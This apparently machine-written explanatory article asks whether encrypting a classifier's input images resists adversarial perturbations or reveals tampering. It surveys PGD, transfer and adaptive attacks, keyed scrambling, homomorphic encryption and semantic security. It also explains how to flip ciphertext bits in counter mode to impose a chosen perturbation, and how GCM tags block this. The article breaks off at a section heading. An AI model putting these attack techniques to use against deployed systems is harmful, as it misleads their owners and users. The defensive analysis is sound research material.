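# Does encrypting a classifier's input images protect against adversarial perturbations, or help detect tampering?

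## Adversarial perturbations and four ways to encrypt an image for a classifier

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the picture that makes the classifier assign a wrong label, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, show a photograph of a cat that a network labelled "tabby" with 48% confidence. After they added faint noise, the network labelled it "mosquito net" with 99.99% confidence.

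Encryption turns readable data (the plaintext) into an unreadable form (the ciphertext) that only someone with the right key can turn back. Since 2018, several research groups have proposed encrypting or scrambling images with a secret key to protect classifiers from adversarial perturbations. In this literature, "encryption" refers to quite different procedures, some of which few cryptographers would call encryption, and each affects a perturbation differently.

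### How an attacker finds a perturbation

To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give its red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. Write x for the image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it, by looking for the change δ that solves this problem:

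maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the test allows. The most common measure of size in this field is the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Software usually rescales colour values to run from 0 to 1, so researchers write a budget of 8 steps out of 255 as ε = 8/255.

If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 250, an attacker limited to ε = 8/255 may change red to anything from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 242 to 255, the maximum. No one would notice the difference in a single pixel, but the attacker may change every value in the image at once, and even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.

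Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search for δ. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of change in each colour value that would raise the loss, and moves every value a small step in that direction. The attacker then moves any value outside the permitted range back to its nearest edge (the "projection") and repeats the procedure from the new image. *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (Hu, Nalisnick and Welling, 2022) uses a typical setting: a random starting point within the budget, steps of 2/255, and 7 or 20 repetitions. If the red value above starts at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε.

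PGD needs the gradient, which an attacker can compute directly only with a copy of the model. In a transfer attack, an attacker without a copy trains a substitute model on similar data, runs PGD on the substitute and sends the result to the real target. This can work because different networks often make the same mistakes. However, *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) notes that perturbations aimed at a particular wrong label transfer much less readily than those aimed at any wrong label.

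An attacker who can't compute the gradient can also use a query attack. The attacker submits many slightly different images to the target and uses the changes in its output to estimate which direction raises the loss. Some query attacks don't estimate the gradient at all. One that AprilPyone and Kiya use alters only one or a few pixels, which it finds by a kind of evolutionary search.

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. If a defence includes a processing step that blocks useful gradients, standard PGD will fail and the defence will look strong. An adaptive attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation and computes gradients through that instead. Detectors are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, point out that an attacker who has a copy of the detector can try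 many examples on it and send only those that it misses. Tests against standard attacks alone are therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and AprilPyone and Kiya themselves write that adaptive attacks have broken most defences that work by preprocessing the image.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a list of assumptions about the attacker. In the white-box model, the attacker knows everything, including the network's weights, the training data and how the defence works. In the black-box model, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs.

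Defences with a key need a threat model in between, which their designers borrow from cryptography. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even when everything except the key is public. Taran and colleagues built their 2018 defence on this principle and described the defence as the first, to their knowledge, with a cryptographic formulation. In the resulting secret-key threat model, the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and often the weights, but not the key. Taran and colleagues consider this the realistic case because every secure system needs some secret. An attacker who also had the key could treat the scrambling as one more known step and run PGD through it.

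Papers on keyed defences use different labels for how much the attacker knows. Hu and colleagues call every setting with a private key "gray-box", and divide it into dark, medium and light according to whether the attacker has none, some or all of the weights. AprilPyone and Kiya use "white-box" for an attacker who has the weights and the algorithm but has to guess the key, which Hu and colleagues would call light gray. So when a paper reports success against white-box attacks, the attacker may not have had the key.

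Taran and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any image to the protected system and see the label it returns. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key, which rules out a query attack on the complete system. Both groups would say that only the key is secret, yet the second attacker has far less to work with. Taran and colleagues also assume that their attacker cannot see the scrambled image inside the system, because anyone who could compare images before and after scrambling could easily work out the key or train a network to imitate the scrambling step.

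A key in this setting is also harder to change than an ordinary cryptographic key, which a bank, for example, can replace in a moment. If a classifier has learned from images scrambled with one key, its owner has to retrain it to use another.

### Four arrangements

The table sets out four procedures that go by the name of encrypting a classifier's input.

| Arrangement | Steps | What the classifier receives |
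|---|---|---|
| Encryption for transport | image → encrypt → send or store → decrypt → classify | the ordinary image |
| Keyed scrambling | image → scramble with a key → classify | the scrambled image |
| Encrypt, clean, decrypt | image → scramble with a key → remove noise → unscramble → classify | a cleaned image in its normal order |
| Homomorphic encryption | image → encrypt → classify the ciphertext → decrypt the label | ciphertext |

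By "encryption", most people mean encryption for transport. A camera or phone encrypts the picture with a standard cipher such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard) and sends it over a network, and the receiving computer decrypts it and runs an ordinary classifier on it. The cipher prevents eavesdroppers from seeing the picture. The sender can add an authentication tag, a short keyed checksum that shows whether anyone has altered the data since. Florencio, Alencar and Lima (2025), in *An End-to-End Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Network*, write that every state-of-the-art network on the market takes plain data as its input, so most commercial systems that use encryption also use it this way.

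In keyed scrambling, the classifier works on the scrambled image, which is never unscrambled. The key determines how the image's values are rearranged. For example, if the key gives the order 3, 4, 2, 1, then the values 10, 20, 30, 40 become 30, 40, 20, 10. The defender trains the classifier on images scrambled with the key, and every later image must be scrambled with the same key for the classifier to recognize it. In the notation of Taran and colleagues, the classifier computes E(P(x, k)), where P scrambles the image x with the key k and E is the network. They shuffled all the pixels of an image together. Most later schemes divide the image into small blocks and shuffle within each block, as *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes step by step.

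The key may be held by the company that runs the classifier, for instance inside a self-driving car, or by the customer who sends images to an online service. When the customer holds it, the purpose is often privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model's creator trains on plain images and then permutes part of the model to match the key. A cloud server can then process scrambled images without having the plain images or the key.

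Scrambling of this kind has to be much weaker than real encryption. A good cipher has a property called diffusion, which means that changing one bit of the plaintext alters much of the output. Diffusion helps keep the content secret, but it is a serious problem for a classifier, which has to give similar answers to similar pictures. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies the idea to computer files rather than photographs. Its defence uses AES as a model but stops short of the full cipher, because full encryption would make the classifier oversensitive to a change in a single bit. Both this defence and the image schemes hide some of the content but leave enough structure for a network to learn from.

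The third arrangement, from Hu and colleagues, uses a key but gives the classifier unscrambled images. They rearrange the pixels with a keyed procedure called the Baker map, then pass the result to a denoiser, a second network they trained to remove adversarial noise from images rearranged in that particular way. Then they put the pixels back in order and pass the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The classifier therefore receives φ⁻¹(g(φ(x))), where x is the input image, φ is the keyed rearrangement, φ⁻¹ is its reverse and g is the denoiser. They chose this method because classifiers lose accuracy on shuffled images, and lose more as the images grow more complex.

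Homomorphic encryption is real encryption that lets a computer calculate on the ciphertext. *On the Statistical Detection of Adversarial Instances over Encrypted Data* (Sheikhalishahi, Nateghizad and colleagues, 2019) uses a well-known example, the Paillier cryptosystem. Multiplying the ciphertexts of 3 and 5 gives a result that decrypts to 8, and raising the ciphertext of 3 to the power 4 gives one that decrypts to 12. A neural network layer mostly adds numbers and multiplies them by known numbers, and fully homomorphic schemes allow more operations. A customer can therefore send an encrypted picture to a server, which classifies it without decrypting it and returns an encrypted answer for the customer to decrypt. The key protects the customer from the server's operator, which reverses the usual roles. In *RobPI* (2026), which studies classification under homomorphic encryption, the attacker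 is a malicious customer and so holds the key.

The name a paper gives its method does not always show which kind of encryption it uses. *Revamping Federated Learning Security from a Defender's Perspective* (Kumar, Mitra and Mohan, 2024) describes its defence as homomorphic encryption. The method swaps an image's rows and columns, reorders the rows according to a secret key, and trains the network on the result. This is keyed scrambling, because the network learns directly from the shuffled pixels.

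### The claim in two forms

People might expect encryption to help in either of two ways. It might make the perturbation fail, so that the classifier still gives the right label, or make the perturbation easier to detect, so that the system can reject the image even if the classifier would have got it wrong. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes defences that produce correct predictions under attack from those that only flag a suspicious input.

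In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) combine robustness and detection in one definition. A defence works if, against every attacker within some limit on computing power, either the model answers mostly correctly or a detector flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. The comparison with natural inputs matters because a detector that flags nine in ten perturbed images is useless if it also flags nine in ten natural ones.

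AprilPyone, Sirichotedumrong and Kiya (2019), in *Adversarial Test on Learnable Image Encryption*, proposed the first form as a hypothesis, that encryption used for privacy might also provide some robustness. Taran and colleagues argue for it from the way most attacks work. PGD and similar attacks need a gradient that runs from the classifier's output back to the pixels, and if a secret step lies in between, the attacker gets the gradient of the wrong system. AprilPyone and Kiya, Hu and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues make versions of the same argument. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* makes a narrower argument, for transfer attacks only, and concedes that examples from entirely unrelated models might still work.

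No researcher appears to have argued in print for the second form of the claim, that encrypting an image in itself exposes an adversarial perturbation, so it is best to treat it as a claim to test. It has intuitive appeal because diffusion turns a small change in the plaintext into a large change in the ciphertext, which sounds easy to notice.

The closest published work uses a secret key in a detector, which is a different idea. In *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022) run two classifiers, one trained on plain images and one on scrambled images, and look for disagreement between their outputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) makes the network output a secret code for each class and leaves the input image unencrypted. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues nearly contradict the claim. They write that existing methods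 fail to detect adversarial examples in encrypted data, and they designed a protocol to make one such method work again.

### Three questions for each arrangement

An attacker can change an image at four points. The earliest is the scene in front of the camera, where someone might stick a small patch on a stop sign so that a car's vision system takes it for a speed limit sign. An attacker can also alter the digital file before encryption, the ciphertext as it crosses a network, or the picture after decryption. Encryption protects only against changes made after the key is applied.

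Attackers differ in whether they know the key or the classifier's weights, and whether they can send images through the complete system and see its outputs. Under homomorphic encryption, the attacker may be the customer who owns the key.

The four methods differ in whether the image is decrypted before classification. With encryption for transport, it is. The scheme of Hu and colleagues also decrypts the image first, but only after the denoiser has run. With keyed scrambling, the image stays scrambled, and the network has learned to classify scrambled images. Homomorphic encryption also leaves the image encrypted, but the calculation on the ciphertext reproduces, at least approximately, the one the same network would have carried out on the plaintext.

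## Perturbations added before the image is encrypted

When an image is encrypted for transport, an attacker can add the perturbation before encryption. The attacker may be the sender, who runs PGD on a photograph and then encrypts the result, or someone who has put a patch on a stop sign. In both cases, the plaintext is x + δ, the perturbed image.

### Decryption returns the perturbed image

A cipher is useful only if decryption exactly undoes encryption. Rosulek (2021), in *Security Against Chosen Plaintext Attacks*, a chapter of a cryptography textbook, writes the requirement like this:

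Dec(k, v, Enc(k, v, m)) = m for every k, v and m

Here m is the message, k is the key and v is a nonce, a number that the sender uses only once, so that encrypting the same message twice gives two different ciphertexts. The rule holds for every message, including one that would fool a neural network. With m = x + δ it becomes:

Dec(k, v, Enc(k, v, x + δ)) = x + δ

The classifier therefore computes f(x + δ), as it would without encryption. Encryption does not change its robust accuracy against these perturbations, for any attack and any budget ε.

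Some ciphers, including AES in counter mode, use the key and the nonce to generate a pad, which is a long string of random-looking bytes. They combine the pad with the message by XOR, which flips a bit of the message wherever the pad has a 1. Suppose an attacker has raised a red value from 123 to 128, and the pad's byte at that position is 90. The encrypted byte is then 218 instead of 33. The receiver applies the same pad again, which turns 218 back into 128. The attacker's change of 5 produces a difference of 185 in the encrypted byte, but the difference is 5 again after decryption.

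Designers of image ciphers test whether decryption recovers the original image exactly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image Encryption via Data-Identified Discrete Chaotic Maps*, encrypted a 256 × 256 greyscale picture of the Moon's surface and report that decryption recovered it without loss. Decryption would therefore also have restored any perturbation added before encryption, even a change of one grey level in one pixel.

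An authentication tag doesn't reveal a perturbation added before encryption, because the sender computes the tag from the already perturbed image, so the tag is valid. Compressing or shrinking the image before sending it may weaken the perturbation, but that effect doesn't depend on encryption.

### Can anyone see the perturbation in the ciphertext?

Encrypting the images doesn't help a network monitor without the key detect and block perturbed ones. Under the standard definition of secure encryption, no practical program can distinguish the ciphertext of a perturbed image from that of a clean one without the key.

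This definition is called semantic security. Informally, an eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext learns nothing about the message except its length. Cryptographers usually work with an equivalent condition, indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), which can be described as a game. A referee secretly picks a key and a side, "left" or "right". A player submits two messages of equal length, and the referee encrypts the one on the chosen side and returns the ciphertext. The player can repeat this many times with any such pair of messages, while the key and side stay the same. The player then has to name the side. The encryption is secure if no practical program can do noticeably better than guessing.

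Now suppose someone has built a keyless test that flags 60% of the ciphertexts of perturbed images and only 50% of the ciphertexts of clean ones. That is a poor detector, but a player could win the game with it:

1. Pick a clean image x at random and compute a perturbed version, x + δ, with PGD.
2. Submit the pair, with x on the left and x + δ on the right.
3. Run the test on the ciphertext that the referee returns.
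4. Repeat with other images, and count how often the test flags the ciphertext.

A rate near 60% means that the referee chose "right", and a rate near 50% means "left". A thousand images would almost certainly be enough to tell the two rates apart. The test would therefore break the encryption, so if the encryption is secure, no such test exists. The same reasoning applies to any gap between the rates that is large enough to be useful.

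IND-CPA security means that even a neural network trained on labelled ciphertexts would fail to detect the perturbations. In the IND-CPA game, a player can submit the same image on both sides and so know what the returned ciphertext contains, whichever side the referee chose. By repeating this, the player can collect a large labelled training set under the key in use, and the security guarantee still holds.

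The argument depends on the cipher being secure. Nobody has proved that properly used AES is secure, though decades of attempts to break it have failed. The argument also doesn't account for length, which encryption does not hide. Two uncompressed images of the same dimensions have the same length, but noise compresses badly, so a perturbed image might produce a slightly larger compressed file and a slightly longer ciphertext. This would be a weak clue, since the file sizes of ordinary photographs differ far more than that.

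A tester who holds the key can decrypt the image and run an ordinary detector on it. The ciphertext adds no further evidence of a perturbation, because it depends only on the image, the key and the nonce, and the key and nonce are normally independent of whether the image contains a perturbation.

### The avalanche effect and how researchers measure it

In a good block cipher (one that, like AES, encrypts data in blocks of fixed size), diffusion takes the form of the avalanche effect: flipping a single bit of the input block flips about half the bits of the output block. Papers on image encryption measure sensitivity of this kind with two numbers. The researcher takes two images that differ very slightly, encrypts both under the same key, and compares the ciphertexts C₁ and C₂ pixel by pixel. For images of M by N pixels with values from 0 to 255:

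NPCR = (number of positions where C₁ and C₂ differ) / (M × N) × 100%

UACI = (sum of |C₁ − C₂| over all positions) / (255 × M × N) × 100%

NPCR (number of pixels change rate) is the share of pixels that changed. UACI (unified average changing intensity) is the average size of the change as a share of the largest possible change.

The benchmark for both measures is their expected value for two images of random noise. Two random bytes have a 1 in 256 chance of matching, so the expected NPCR is 255/256, or 99.61%. They differ by about 85.33 on average, and dividing by the largest possible difference, 255, gives an expected UACI of 33.46%.

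Li and colleagues ran the usual test on their Moon picture. They chose 50 pixels at random and flipped the lowest bit of each in turn, a change of one step in 255, which is far below the usual perturbation budget. They then encrypted each altered picture under the same key as the original. The average NPCR was 99.66% and the average UACI was 33.58%. Alghawli and Darwish report similar figures for their own cipher in *Secure medical image encryption for healthcare applications* (2026).

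The test compares two ciphertexts, but someone trying to detect an attack has only one, so the test does not show that a perturbation would be noticed under such a cipher. The second ciphertext would have to come from encrypting the clean image under the same key, and a defender who had the clean image would not need to classify the suspicious one.

Even with a second ciphertext for comparison, the scores reveal little about the change. Encryptions of two unrelated photographs would also score about 99.61% and 33.46%, as would two encryptions of the same photograph under a cipher that uses a fresh nonce each time. The scores reveal a small change only when the cipher is deterministic, meaning that the same image and key always give the same ciphertext. Rosulek shows that deterministic encryption can never be IND-CPA secure, because an eavesdropper can tell when someone sends the same message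 twice.

The cipher of Li and colleagues is deterministic, and its equations show that a good score can mean little. It shuffles the rows and columns, then makes four passes along the pixels in alternating directions. Each pass adds to every pixel a number derived from the key, plus the result for the previous pixel, and keeps the remainder after division by 256. Subtracting one ciphertext from another made under the same key cancels out the numbers derived from the key. If one pixel is raised by 1, that pixel and all the later ones are higher by exactly 1 after the first pass, whatever the key. An eavesdropper with both ciphertexts could undo all four passes by subtraction and find how much every pixel had changed, though in shuffled order. The results also show signs of this regularity. The 50 NPCR values ranged from 99.03% to 99.98%, whereas for random images of this size the figure would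 almost never be more than 0.1 points from 99.61%.

Cryptographers have criticized these measures before. *When an attacker meets a cipher-image in 2018* (2019) describes a study in which researchers built four deliberately insecure image ciphers and ran the field's standard tests on them, including NPCR and UACI. The ciphers did so well that the researchers concluded the tests are no use for judging security. *Cryptanalysis of an Image Block Encryption Algorithm Based on Chaotic Maps* (2019) cites scores above 99% for four insecure ciphers and also says the criterion is not credible.

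### When the ciphertext does leak

The argument from semantic security fails if the encryption isn't semantically secure, and even AES can be used in a way that isn't. AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes, and a "mode" is a method of applying it to longer data. The simplest mode, electronic codebook (ECB), encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical plaintext blocks give identical ciphertext blocks.

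This matters a great deal for simple pictures such as those in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is greyscale and 28 pixels square, so at one byte per pixel it fills exactly 49 AES blocks, many of them entirely black. ECB mode encrypts every all-black block to the same 16 bytes, so the ciphertext still shows roughly where the ink is.

Neural networks can learn to classify images encrypted in ECB mode. In *Investigating Protection of Deep Learning Visual Features on ECB Encrypted Images* (2021), networks trained on MNIST digits encrypted with AES in ECB mode reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers tested a trained network on images encrypted with a different key, or on the original images, accuracy fell below 10%, because the network had learned what black looks like under one particular key. *Application of Deep Learning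 in Classification of Encrypted Images* reports 100% accuracy on images encrypted in ECB mode with AES and three other ciphers.

Better modes also leak if they are misused. In cipher block chaining (CBC), the sender mixes each block with the previous block's ciphertext before encrypting it. The first block is mixed with an initialization vector, which should be new and unpredictable for each message. *Conformal Prediction for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Balinsky, Krzemiński and Balinsky, 2025) deliberately used the same key and initialization vector for all of MNIST. A small network reached 36.88% accuracy on the encrypted digits, compared with 98.11% on the plain ones. This is probably because two images that begin with the same blocks have the same ciphertext up to the first block that differs, which reveals how far down the image the digit starts. When each image had its own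 key, accuracy fell to 9.56%, which is no better than chance, as expected under semantic security.

*On the unreasonable effectiveness of CNNs* (2020) describes a similar misuse of counter mode. The researchers trained a network to recover photographs from ciphertexts made with the same key and initialization vector each time, so every photograph was XORed with the same pad.

The results in *Measure the Psychometric Functions of Deep Learning Models* are harder to interpret. Yao and Xu encrypted brain scans of four classes with AES and three other ciphers, and their networks classified about 40% correctly. They compare this with the 25% that a person would get by guessing, but always answering "no tumor" would have scored 31% on their test set. They don't say which encryption mode they used, so it is unclear how the networks beat 31%.

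None of these results is about detecting perturbations. Telling a 1 from a 7 depends on where the ink is, which ECB preserves because identical blocks stay identical after encryption. ECB does not preserve similarity between blocks, so changing one pixel in a black block by one intensity level turns the encrypted block into 16 unrelated bytes, just as turning the whole block white would.

A crude detector could still work on images like these without the key. A PGD perturbation that alters the black background unevenly would make most of the repeated blocks disappear, and an observer could notice their absence in the encrypted image. But faint, harmless scanner noise would have the same effect, and an attacker who knew about the test could leave the black blocks alone. The detector would have far fewer repeated blocks to check in photographs of real scenes, because camera noise leaves few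 groups of 16 bytes identical. In *Distinguishing Lightweight Block Ciphers in Encrypted Images*, Mishra, Pal and colleagues (2021) found a related dependence on image content. They trained networks to recognize which of three ciphers had produced an encrypted image, and accuracy depended partly on how often the pixel values changed in the original picture.

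## Changes made to the encrypted image, and how they are detected

An attacker on the network between the sender and the receiver can't read the encrypted image without the key, but can still alter its bytes. The receiver then decrypts the altered ciphertext and gives the result to the classifier. Depending on how the sender encrypted the image, that result may be a cleanly perturbed picture or an obviously damaged one. The examples below assume an uncompressed image with one byte per colour value.

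### Flipping bits in counter mode

In counter mode (CTR), as in any stream cipher, the sender XORs the image with a pad. XOR treats every bit separately, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips only the same bit of the decrypted image. Cryptographers call such ciphertext malleable. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, Dworkin (2007) describes this malleability as arguably a more serious weakness than the loss of secrecy from reusing a pad.

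A pixel's red value of 118 is 01110110 in binary, so the bit worth 8 is 0. If the pad's byte at that position is 90, the encrypted byte is 44. Flipping the bit worth 8 in the encrypted byte turns 44 into 36, which decrypts to 126. The attacker has raised the red value by 8, the most that a budget of 8/255 allows, without needing the key or the pad.

An attacker who knows the image can impose any perturbation. The attacker XORs each original value with the desired one to find which bits to flip. Changing 118 to 121, for example, requires flipping the four lowest bits. The attacker can run PGD on a private copy of the picture, work out the flips for every byte and apply them to the ciphertext. The classifier then receives exactly x + δ, as if the attacker had perturbed the image before encryption. This attack is realistic when the picture is public, such as a product photograph or a scan from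 an open dataset.

An attacker who doesn't know the image can choose the size of each change but not its sign. Flipping the bit worth 8 in every byte moves every colour value by 8 steps, some up and some down, depending on bits the attacker can't see. For example, a red value of 126 would fall to 118.

This makes the attack far weaker. To a first approximation, the change in loss is the change to each of the image's n colour values, multiplied by the gradient at that value and summed. FGSM gives every change the same sign as its gradient, so all n terms are positive. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and if they are of similar size, the total is typically about √n times a single term. A thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so √n is about 55, and the blind attack raises the loss roughly 55 times less than FGSM would.

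An attacker who knows a pixel's approximate value can predict the effect of flipping some of its bits. For example, if the value lies between 112 and 119, the bit worth 8 is a 0, so flipping it will raise the value. An attacker may be able to guess the brightness of a clear sky or a white wall closely enough to do this.

Compression makes it easier to notice changes made without knowing the original file. In a JPEG, one flipped bit can corrupt the decoding of much of the data after it, so the picture usually shows obvious damage. Compression doesn't stop an attacker who knows all of the original file, who can turn it into any other file of the same length.

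### Block modes and shuffling

Cipher block chaining (CBC) responds differently. Preneel (2014), in *Modes of Operation*, gives the decryption rule as:

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is a block of ciphertext, Pᵢ is the corresponding block of the image, D is AES decryption with the key, and ⊕ is XOR. If the attacker flips one bit of Cᵢ, D(Cᵢ) becomes 16 unrelated bytes, which garbles about five colour pixels. Decryption also XORs Cᵢ into the next image block, so the same bit flips there, and the attacker can choose which bit that is. All later blocks decrypt correctly.

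The garbled block makes a faint perturbation practically impossible. A value of 118 replaced by a random byte changes by about 64 steps on average, eight times the usual perturbation budget of 8 steps. The chance that all 16 bytes land within 8 steps of their original values is less than one in 10¹⁸. An attacker who wants to control every second block has to garble the blocks in between, which turns half the picture into coloured noise.

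The initialization vector is an exception. It takes the place of the previous ciphertext block when the receiver decrypts the first block, so flipping its bits changes the first 16 bytes of the image without garbling anything. Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, point out that the sender therefore has to protect the vector against alteration. In an image without a file header, those bytes hold the first five pixels of the top row. That is a small part of the image, but some attacks need to change only a few pixels.

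In electronic codebook mode (ECB), and in XTS, a mode for encrypting disks, a flipped bit garbles only its own block. Mouha and Dworkin note that ECB also allows an attacker to replace one block with another without disturbing the neighbours. In an ECB-encrypted MNIST digit, the all-black blocks are easy to recognize because they repeat. The attacker could copy one over a block that contains ink to erase part of the digit. The decrypted image would have no garbled pixels to reveal the edit.

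If a cipher only shuffles pixels, decryption moves any change made to the encrypted image to another position. For example, if the attacker adds 8 to a value in the shuffled image, unshuffling returns that value to its original place, still 8 too high. Without the key, the attacker controls the size and sign of each change but not its final position, so a computed perturbation ends up scattered at random. The scattered perturbation stays within the same size limit and is no easier to see than the original.

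| Encryption | Effect of flipping one ciphertext bit | Does the damage show? |
|---|---|---|
| CTR or another stream cipher | flips the same bit of the image | not if the bit is a low one |
| CBC, image data | garbles 16 bytes and flips one bit in the next block | yes, as a short streak of wrong colours |
| CBC, initialization vector | flips the same bit in the first 16 bytes | not if the bit is a low one |
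| ECB or XTS | garbles 16 bytes | yes, as a short streak |
| Shuffling only | changes one value, in another position | not if the bit is a low one |

A strong avalanche effect during encryption doesn't guarantee one during decryption. In CBC, changing one bit of plaintext alters all the ciphertext from that block to the end, but changing one bit of ciphertext alters only one block and one further bit of plaintext (Mouha, 2023). The chaotic cipher of Li, Wang and colleagues has the same asymmetry. Its decryption subtracts neighbouring values, so raising one encrypted value by 1 changes only a handful of pixels, by a few steps each.

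Garbled pixels are also an unreliable sign of tampering. A streak five pixels long is easy to miss in a 12-megapixel photograph, and a classifier that accepts any array of numbers will still label the damaged picture. Mouha and Dworkin write that cryptographers once assumed CBC gave some protection against tampering, because an alteration would randomize part of the message and cause a simple checksum inside it to fail. Attackers broke a version of the Secure Shell protocol that relied on this idea. Mouha and Dworkin conclude that it is wrong to expect changes in the ciphertext to produce detectable changes in the plaintext, and that modes such as CBC need a separate cryptographic check. TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web pages, dropped every mode that provides only secrecy.

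### How an authentication tag works

Authenticated encryption combines a cipher with such a check. The form that Dworkin specifies, AES-GCM (Galois/Counter Mode), is counter mode with a tag. The sender's software performs four steps:

1. It encrypts a block of 128 zero bits with AES to get a secret number, H.
2. It encrypts the image in counter mode, using the key and a fresh nonce.
3. It divides the ciphertext into blocks of 16 bytes, adds a last block that records the length, and combines all m blocks into one number: S = X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H.
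4. It XORs S with one more block of pad, which it uses for nothing else, to get the tag.

The multiplication takes place in a Galois field, a number system with 2¹²⁸ elements in which addition is XOR. The tag can also cover data that the sender leaves unencrypted, such as a sequence number.

The receiver recomputes the tag from the ciphertext it received and compares the result with the tag sent alongside it. If the two match, the software returns the decrypted image. Otherwise it returns only an error code, so the classifier never receives the altered image.

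An attacker who changes the ciphertext must also change the tag to match, and the required change depends on H, which the attacker doesn't know. A guess at that change is right only if H solves a polynomial equation of degree at most m. Such an equation has at most m solutions among the 2¹²⁸ possible values of H, so the guess succeeds with a probability of at most about m/2¹²⁸. Dworkin gives the same figure for a known attack on GCM, and 1/2¹²⁸ for an attacker who picks a tag at random.

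A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, fills 9,408 blocks, and the length block brings the total to 9,409. With a 128-bit tag, each forgery attempt then has about one chance in 3.6 × 10³⁴ of succeeding. An attacker who made a billion attempts a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in a billion of succeeding even once.

An image with one colour value changed by a single step fails the check as surely as a completely different picture, and an intact image always passes. The check is therefore a nearly perfect detector of adversarial perturbations made in transit, but it can't distinguish them from transmission errors, which produce the same error code.

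The protection depends on the sender never using the same nonce twice with one key, because an attacker who collects two such ciphertexts can probably work out H, forge tags at will and flip bits as in plain counter mode. Short tags are also risky. With a 32-bit tag, which the 2007 standard permits for some audio and video, the forgery would succeed about once in 456,000 attempts on the image above. NIST has since decided to remove tags shorter than 96 bits from the standard. In June 2026, it was still seeking views through its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* before a first draft of the revision.

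A valid tag shows only that nobody without the key has altered the data since someone with the key made the tag. It doesn't reveal changes made to the image before the tag was made or after the receiver decrypted the image. An attacker can also record a genuine message and resend it undetected, unless the receiver checks something like a sequence number. Every device that holds the key has to be trustworthy, because any of them can produce a valid tag.

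A digital signature reduces the last problem. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures. If a camera signed each picture as it took it, the attacker would have to put something misleading in front of the camera, break into it, or tamper with the receiving computer after the check. A patch on a stop sign would still work, since the camera would sign an accurate picture of the patch.

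### Hashes and recompressed images

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a fixed string of 256 bits, called a digest. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest. The function has no key, so an attacker who alters an image can compute a new digest for it. Comparing digests is therefore useful only if the receiver gets the original digest in a way the attacker can't interfere with. Signature schemes usually sign the digest rather than the whole file.

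Hashes, tags and signatures all test for exact equality, so they also fail when an image is changed for an innocent reason, such as when a photo-sharing service recompresses it as a JPEG. JPEG compression divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each square by 64 numbers, called DCT coefficients (after the discrete cosine transform), which measure how much coarse and fine pattern it contains. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step size, with larger steps at lower quality settings. People may see no difference after recompression, but the bytes have changed, so a detector that treated every failed check as an attack would reject every legitimate picture that passed through the service.

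If the image stays encrypted from the camera to the classifier, nobody in between can recompress it, so the receiver can verify the tag and then resize the picture. Exact checks are poorly suited to pictures that reach the classifier through other people's software, which may recompress them.

Oke and Babaagba, in *Image Forgery Detection using Cryptography and Deep Learning*, tried to use SHA-256 to tell real photographs from tampered ones. Their cleaned dataset had 2,376 real and 871 tampered images. They resized and smoothed each image, computed a digest from its colour channels and measured the numerical distance between digests. They report an accuracy of 73.20% at a threshold of 0.0003. By their counts, the method detected one tampered image and missed 869. Since 73.2% of the images were real, always answering "real" would have given the same accuracy.

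A neural network that Oke and Babaagba trained on the digests reached 72.70%, while one they trained on the pictures reached 89.08%. These results are unsurprising, because SHA-256 is designed to remove any resemblance between the digests of similar files. A single digest carries no usable trace of editing, and the distance between two digests shows only whether the files differ. If they had compared each tampered picture's digest with a trusted digest of its original, nearly every pair should have differed, so their low detection rate is not evidence against the normal use of hashes.

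They suggest that a better hash would help reduce adversarial attacks on neural networks, but all the tampered images they tested were conventional forgeries, with no adversarial perturbations.

### Watermarks that tolerate some changes

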